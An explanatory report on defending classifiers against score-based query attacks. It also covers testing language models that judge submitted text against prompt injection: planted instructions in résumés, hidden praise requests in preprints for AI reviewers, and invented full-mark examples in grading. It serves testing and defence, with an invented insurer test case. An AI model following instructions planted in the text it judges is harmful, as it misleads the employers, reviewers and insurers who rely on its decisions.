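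Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, alters a classifier's scores so that an attacker who is getting closer to success appears to be getting further away. Its first version failed once attackers did the opposite of what the scores suggested. The second version mixes stretches of rising and falling scores, and its developers claimed that it resisted adaptive attacks. Two studies, one by Fu and colleagues and the other *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), each found that an attacker can get past it by switching direction whenever progress stops. In the second study, this raised the success rate of the Square Attack from 46% to 81%.

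Dashed Line Defense makes the displayed margin jump between two lines. On one line, a smaller true margin gives a smaller displayed margin, and on the other it gives a larger one. The lines alternate over very short intervals, so an attacker can't easily tell which one applies. With the settings in the paper, a true margin of 5.0 appears as 0.30, a margin of 4.6 as 5.02, and a margin of 4.0 as 0.60. An attacker whose current input has a true margin of 5.0 would reject the other two inputs because their displayed margins are larger, although both are closer to changing the label.

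The same input always gets the same score. If the score were chosen at random, an attacker could repeat a query until it returned two different scores and then work out which line each came from. Fu and colleagues put the average number of repeats at five, but for two equally likely scores it is three.

**Random Logit Scaling** multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query. This preserves their order but changes the confidences. If the true confidences are 0.70 and 0.30, multiplying the logits by 0.5 lowers the top confidence to 0.60, and multiplying them by 3 raises it to 0.93. A score can therefore rise or fall even when the attacker submits the same input again.

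*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) introduces **Gradient Confusion**. For each query, the method uses the model's true gradient to look for confidence scores that point the attacker away from the direction that would change the label. It needs access to the model's internal calculations and makes each answer take about 15% longer.

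All three papers tested the Square Attack on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

| | Dashed Line Defense | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based attacks tested | Square Attack only | Six | Four |
| Query budget | 2,500 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Square Attack success without the defence | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| With the defence | 28% | 60%, or 49% with a wider random range | 34% |
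| Best adaptive attack tested | 39% | Up to 76%, on smaller images | 30% |
| Effect on scores | Shifts the margin by up to 6 | Raises average calibration error from 2.7% to 4.0–4.5%, on smaller images | Changes confidences by 0.58 in total, on average |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each column uses a different model and the adaptive tests differ greatly in strength. Dashtbani and colleagues had the attacker average repeated answers to the same query, the obvious response to random scores. With 25 answers per step, the attack succeeded on 76% of the images, even though the defence used its widest random range.

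The best tactic against Dashed Line Defense was to accept some changes that made the displayed score worse. This attack succeeded on 39% of the images with the defence and only 42% without it, so it is weak even against an undefended model. A better attack might succeed much more often.

The adaptive tests of Gradient Confusion are weaker still. Averaging ten answers wastes nine of every ten queries when the defence always gives the same answer, and the other tactic, switching direction, was designed to counter AAA. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 34% of the images. It is therefore largely unknown how well Gradient Confusion resists attacks designed specifically for it.

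### What happens to the meaning of the scores

An honest clinic may use its score to decide whether a claim needs more evidence. With two classes, a true margin of 5.0 means a confidence of 0.99, but Dashed Line Defense would display 0.57. If the clinic then corrected an error and the true margin changed, the displayed score could move in the wrong direction. The defence therefore misleads honest users in the same way that it misleads attackers.

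The damage from Random Logit Scaling can be larger than it looks in the table. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. With the widest random range, it is 4.5%, almost exactly the model's error rate, as one would expect if nearly every score were close to 100%. A page that rounds to two decimals would show a true confidence of 0.70 as 1.00 more than 99% of the time. If the insurer's classifier were right on only 80% of claims, near-certain scores would give a calibration error of about 20%.

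Gradient Confusion distorted the scores most among the five defences that Javeri and colleagues compared. They limited the total change to 0.5 but measured an average of 0.58. With two classes, that change would lower a confidence of 0.93 to 0.64.

None of the three defences changes the label, so none stops a label-only attack such as DPAttack. Altering the scores can therefore give the insurer little more protection than removing them, and removing them wouldn't misinform honest clinics. Altered scores might still suit a service whose customers' software requires a number but makes little use of its exact value.

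### Checking whether a defence works

The tester should first attack an isolated copy of the classifier without the defence, then repeat the attack on the same claims with the defence in place. After that, the tester should make these changes:

1. Give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, apart from any secret random values. Against a detector, the attacker should spread queries over every account in the scope and vary their order. Against altered scores, the attacker should try repeating queries, switching direction and accepting apparent setbacks.
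2. Increase the query budget tenfold, to see whether the defence stops the attack or only delays it.
3. Ignore the scores and use a label-only attack.
4. Build altered claims on a substitute model and submit each one once, which leaves no series of similar queries to detect.

Suppose the insurer alters its scores and gets the following invented results on its 500 inflated claims.

| Attack | Claims changed to "pay" without the defence | With the defence |
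|---|---|---|
| Score search, attacker doesn't know the defence, 1,000 queries | 31 | 4 |
| Score search, attacker knows the defence, 1,000 queries | 31 | 17 |
| The same, 10,000 queries | 38 | 33 |
| Label-only search, 1,000 queries | 24 | 24 |
| Transferred claims, one query each | 6 | 6 |

The first row would meet the pass mark of 5 claims, but an attacker with the same budget can change at least 24 by ignoring the scores. The tester should also count the claims changed by at least one attack, because different attacks may succeed on different claims.

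To evaluate a detector, the tester should record whether each attack succeeded before the first alarm, since an alarm on query 45 is of little use if the clinic found its answer on query 11. The tester should then replay several weeks of real pre-checks, including some from clinics that corrected a claim several times, and count the false alarms per day and per clinic.

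## Testing language models that make decisions from submitted text

Some organisations use language models to rank job applicants, review research papers, assess claims or moderate posts. The person being judged supplies the text, so they have a motive and an opportunity to influence the decision. Suppose the insurer now has its assistant read the letter a clinic attaches to a claim and recommend "pay" or "refer". A clinic with an inflated bill can put an instruction to recommend payment in the letter, without having to search for an adversarial example.

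### Why the model can follow instructions in a letter

A language model receives its task and the submitted text as one sequence of tokens. For each claim, the insurer's software would join its own instructions, the clinic's letter and a request for a recommendation. The software can put markers around the letter, and developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions. But the markers are also tokens, and the model has only learned to treat the text between them differently. Nothing outside the model stops it from following an instruction in the letter. A payment system, by contrast, can reject anything but a number in the amount field.

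According to *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025), prompt injection works because language models can't reliably distinguish an operator's instructions from a user's question or from outside data. The decoy problems that waste computation exploit the same weakness.

### Instructions and persuasive wording

A clinic could also describe a routine infusion as urgent and essential. Such persuasive wording describes the case but leaves the decision to the reader, while a prompt injection instructs the model what to decide. A tester should measure the two separately, because a filter that removed every instruction would leave the persuasive wording in place. Persuasive wording may also influence a human examiner.

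Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job, then added one sentence to a résumé and had the models rank all ten again, over 100 rounds. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. The paper calls both "prompt injection", although only the second gives the model an instruction. The test used one pool in which all ten candidates had five years of experience and a mixed pool in which five had five years and five had ten. The table gives the average number of places the candidate gained and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the candidate rose.

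| Model and candidate | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, equal pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, equal pool | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, less experienced candidate in mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| GPT-4o-mini, less experienced candidate in mixed pool | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked equal candidates, praise worked as well as an instruction. An employer that used this model and removed only instructions from submitted text would still have a serious problem. The study measured ranks, not interviews, so a rise from ninth place to sixth counts as a success even if the employer interviews only three people.

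The advantage shrank as more candidates added the same sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, the advantage was close to zero once about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence, because only one candidate can be ranked first.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

In July 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that contained hidden requests for AI reviewers to praise them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science (Crouse, 2025, *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*).

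The authors had hidden the text in white or tiny letters, which people overlook but software still extracts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the web for papers containing typical phrases on arXiv, the site that hosted the 17 preprints, and found 18. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Anyone can also download the source files of many arXiv papers, where the hidden text is easy to read (Blog of the APA, *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, 2025).

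Lin's count of eighteen papers with hidden text is a minimum, because his search could find only the phrases he thought of, and authors could have hidden text in the version they sent to a conference and removed it before posting the paper publicly. He found no cases on four other preprint sites.

It is also unclear whether the hidden text worked. Collu and colleagues added one of the real instructions to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times with the instruction and five times without it. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other. GPT-4o already rated both papers highly, so their ratings had little room to rise.

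According to The Decoder, a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and said that one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended it as a response to reviewers who use AI themselves. Lin rejects this defence because someone setting a real trap for such reviewers would not need to ask for praise.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) considers hidden text intended to get a favourable review scientific misconduct, even where reviewers aren't allowed to use language models. Its *Publication Ethics* compares the practice to offering a bribe to someone who isn't allowed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among the papers accepted for 2025 but didn't reject them, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably arranged their travel.

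For each paper submitted to ICML 2026, the organisers chose two random phrases from a list of 170,000 and added hidden text asking a language model to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. ICML rejected 497 papers because a reviewer responsible for each one had broken this agreement.

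In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. This figure doesn't show how often authors could change a decision, because models may follow an instruction to write two harmless phrases more often than one to praise a bad paper.

The NeurIPS conference used a similar method in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer saw the hidden text after converting a paper to another format, assumed its authors had put it there, and at first rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper.

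### How much the instructions change scores

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers submitted to two AI conferences in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They added text that looked like an ordinary notice on the page but became a request for a positive review when software extracted it. Among the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, the share that rose to 8 or more was 71% for Gemini 3 Flash and 67% for GPT-4o-mini, but under 2% for GPT-5.4.

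This is good evidence that models differ greatly, though part of the gap comes from how strictly they score. GPT-5.4 scored about nine in ten papers below 8 before any manipulation, so many of those scores may have had more room to rise. Llama 3.3 70B scored so few papers below 8 that its results are based on about 40 papers.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, had five models grade 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions. They tried to raise the scores with handwritten instructions, instructions that another language model had refined, and long series of invented examples in which answers got full marks regardless of quality. On average, 57% of the attempts succeeded. Either kind of instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores in fewer than 10% of attempts, but the invented examples worked more often. These examples contain no explicit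 command, so a tester who tries only commands would miss this weakness.

In this study, any rise in score counted as a success, however small. A model can score the same answer slightly differently when grading it again, so some of these rises might have happened without any manipulation.

### A paired test for the insurer

In a paired test, the tester submits each case with and without the manipulation, so differences between cases don't affect the comparison. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues did this with 180 medical manuscripts and four models in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (2026). After a model recommended accepting or rejecting a manuscript, they added hidden text asking for the opposite. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases (84%). But they ran each version only once per model, so they couldn't tell how many recommendations would have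 changed on a second run without the hidden text.

Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, repeated each condition 30 times with three older models. Hidden text raised the acceptance rate from 0% to nearly 100%. But they used only four versions of one urology paper, and repeated tests of one paper reveal little about others. The insurer needs to test many claims and run each one several times.

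1. Choose 200 inflated claims that experienced examiners agree should be referred.
2. Make two copies of each clinic's letter that differ only in the planted instruction.
3. Submit each copy ten times in random order, with the same settings as the live service. This takes 4,000 queries.
4. Count how often each copy gets "pay".

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Number of claims | "Pay" without the instruction | "Pay" with the instruction |
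|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |
| 18 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 14 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 8 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Without the instruction, the assistant pays an average of 14 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.5 = 8.2 of the 200 claims per run. With it, the average is 18 + 14 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.9 = 29.4, so the instruction adds about 21 wrong payments per run. The scope allowed planted instructions to change at most 2 of 200 summaries, and the assistant fails badly by the same standard.

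The repeats measure ordinary variation. If the tester compared two runs of the unaltered letters, about five claims would change from "refer" to "pay" and about five would change the other way, so a tester who ran each version once couldn't check a limit of 2.

A change in the average score may not show how many decisions changed. Suppose the model gives each of 200 claims a risk score from 0 to 100 and refers those that score 50 or more. An instruction that lowers every score by 4 points may change only three decisions. An instruction that lowers 16 scores from 80 to 30 and leaves the rest unchanged reduces the average by the same amount but changes 16 decisions. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), an inserted instruction raised GPT-4.1's scores for 100 essays by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. That is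 a large effect, but the average doesn't show how many essays would have received a different grade.

The tester should also add a harmless sentence of the same length to a third copy of each letter, and persuasive wording to a fourth. If the harmless sentence changes as many decisions as the instruction, the model is reacting to any added text. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that the effect on Gemini 3 Flash depended heavily on the instruction's wording and position. The tester should therefore try several versions on other claims first and use the strongest in the main test.

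### Removing invisible text

Lin recommends comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text it recognises in an image of the page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspicious. The insurer could also give the model only the text from the image, so the model never receives anything a person couldn't see. This should work against white text and the disguised notice in the study by Li, Xiong and colleagues.

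Text recognition does not protect against visible instructions, which may be all a clinic needs if no examiner will read its letter. It also makes mistakes, and a misread dose or amount could change an honest claim. The insurer should run the comparison on several hundred ordinary letters to count these mistakes and the false alarms.

### Separating instructions from data

The insurer can mark where the letter begins and ends and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. In the grading study by Li, Filippov and colleagues, such warnings changed scores for ordinary answers by less than 1%, but manipulation still succeeded more than 30% of the time on most models.

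Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warning a model doesn't meaningfully help, because 77% of the recommendations still changed. But in 643 of the 720 cases, the hidden text was an instruction to reject a paper the model had accepted, which no author would want. The results are more encouraging for the 77 cases where the instruction was to accept the paper. In those, the number of changed recommendations fell from 58 to 31 with the warning. That is still 40%, which is far too high for a decision that nobody checks, and the figure is imprecise because there were so few cases.

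The tester should count changed decisions rather than mentions of the hidden text. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the hidden text in 61% of the manuscripts, but its recommendation still changed for 179 of the 180.

In the grading study, a separate filter model called PIGuard worked better than a warning alone. The invented examples raised 15–23% of scores with the filter, depending on the grading model, compared with 40–84% with only the warning. The filter figures assume that every answer it caught would get its original score. The insurer could approximate this result by sending every flagged claim to an examiner, who would also receive the claims flagged by mistake. Published defences against prompt injection have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

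### Restricting what the model may decide

The insurer can reduce the damage from a successful attack by giving the model less authority. For example, the model could recommend "refer" but never "pay". Claims it didn't refer would still have to pass the classifier and the ordinary price checks. An instruction to pay could then keep the model from referring a claim, but it couldn't approve one that the other checks would stop.

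The model could also just copy the treatment, dates and amounts into a form, and ordinary software could apply the insurer's rules. An instruction in the submitted text might still make the model copy a false amount, so the software should compare each figure with the bill. Choi and colleagues similarly recommend using language models for structured tasks such as plagiarism checks and leaving scientific judgement to people. According to Lin, the AAAI conference on AI gave every paper in 2026 a review written by AI alone alongside the human ones, but the AI review included no score.

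These limits make the model less useful. If the insurer wanted the assistant to reduce the number of letters examiners read, a model that can only add referrals won't do that.

### Human review

An examiner who reads only the model's summary may make the same mistake as the model. In a study by Choi and colleagues, hidden text reduced the share of reviews that identified every planted flaw from 18.9% to 8.5%. The examiner should therefore read the original letter, and preferably decide before seeing the model's recommendation.

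Examiners can't read every letter, but they can read a random sample of those the model would approve. If they check 5%, a clinic that sends 20 manipulated letters has a 64% chance that an examiner will read at least one. A planted instruction stays in the file, so after finding one, the insurer can search all of that clinic's earlier letters for others. Manipulation through persuasive wording is harder to prove because the clinic can say it was sincere.

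### The case for using these models anyway

When a model that people can manipulate doesn't make the decision, a tired or biased person often does. Tomazini and colleagues cite evidence that human peer review suffers from poor training, bias in favour of high-income countries, fraud and a shortage of reviewers. Models can also help without making the decision. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment at a 2025 AI conference in which 27% of reviewers revised their reviews after receiving optional feedback from a language model.

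Models can make errors even without manipulation, and most models in the study by Li, Xiong and colleagues rated papers more generously than human reviewers did. The insurer should therefore compare the model's total errors with those of examiners working alone. In the invented test above, the model wrongly pays 8.2 of 200 inflated claims without manipulation and 29.4 if every letter contains the instruction. If examiners alone would wrongly pay 20, the model makes fewer of these errors when up to about 55% of the inflated claims contain the instruction. The insurer should make the same comparison for honest claims that the model or an examiner wrongly refers.

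That share could rise quickly if clinics learned that the instruction worked. In hiring, the advantage shrinks as more applicants use such an instruction, because they compete for the same places, but an insurer has no fixed number of claims to pay, so every clinic could profit. The insurer should track how many audited letters contain instructions, and return the decision to examiners if the share nears the level at which the model makes more errors than they do.
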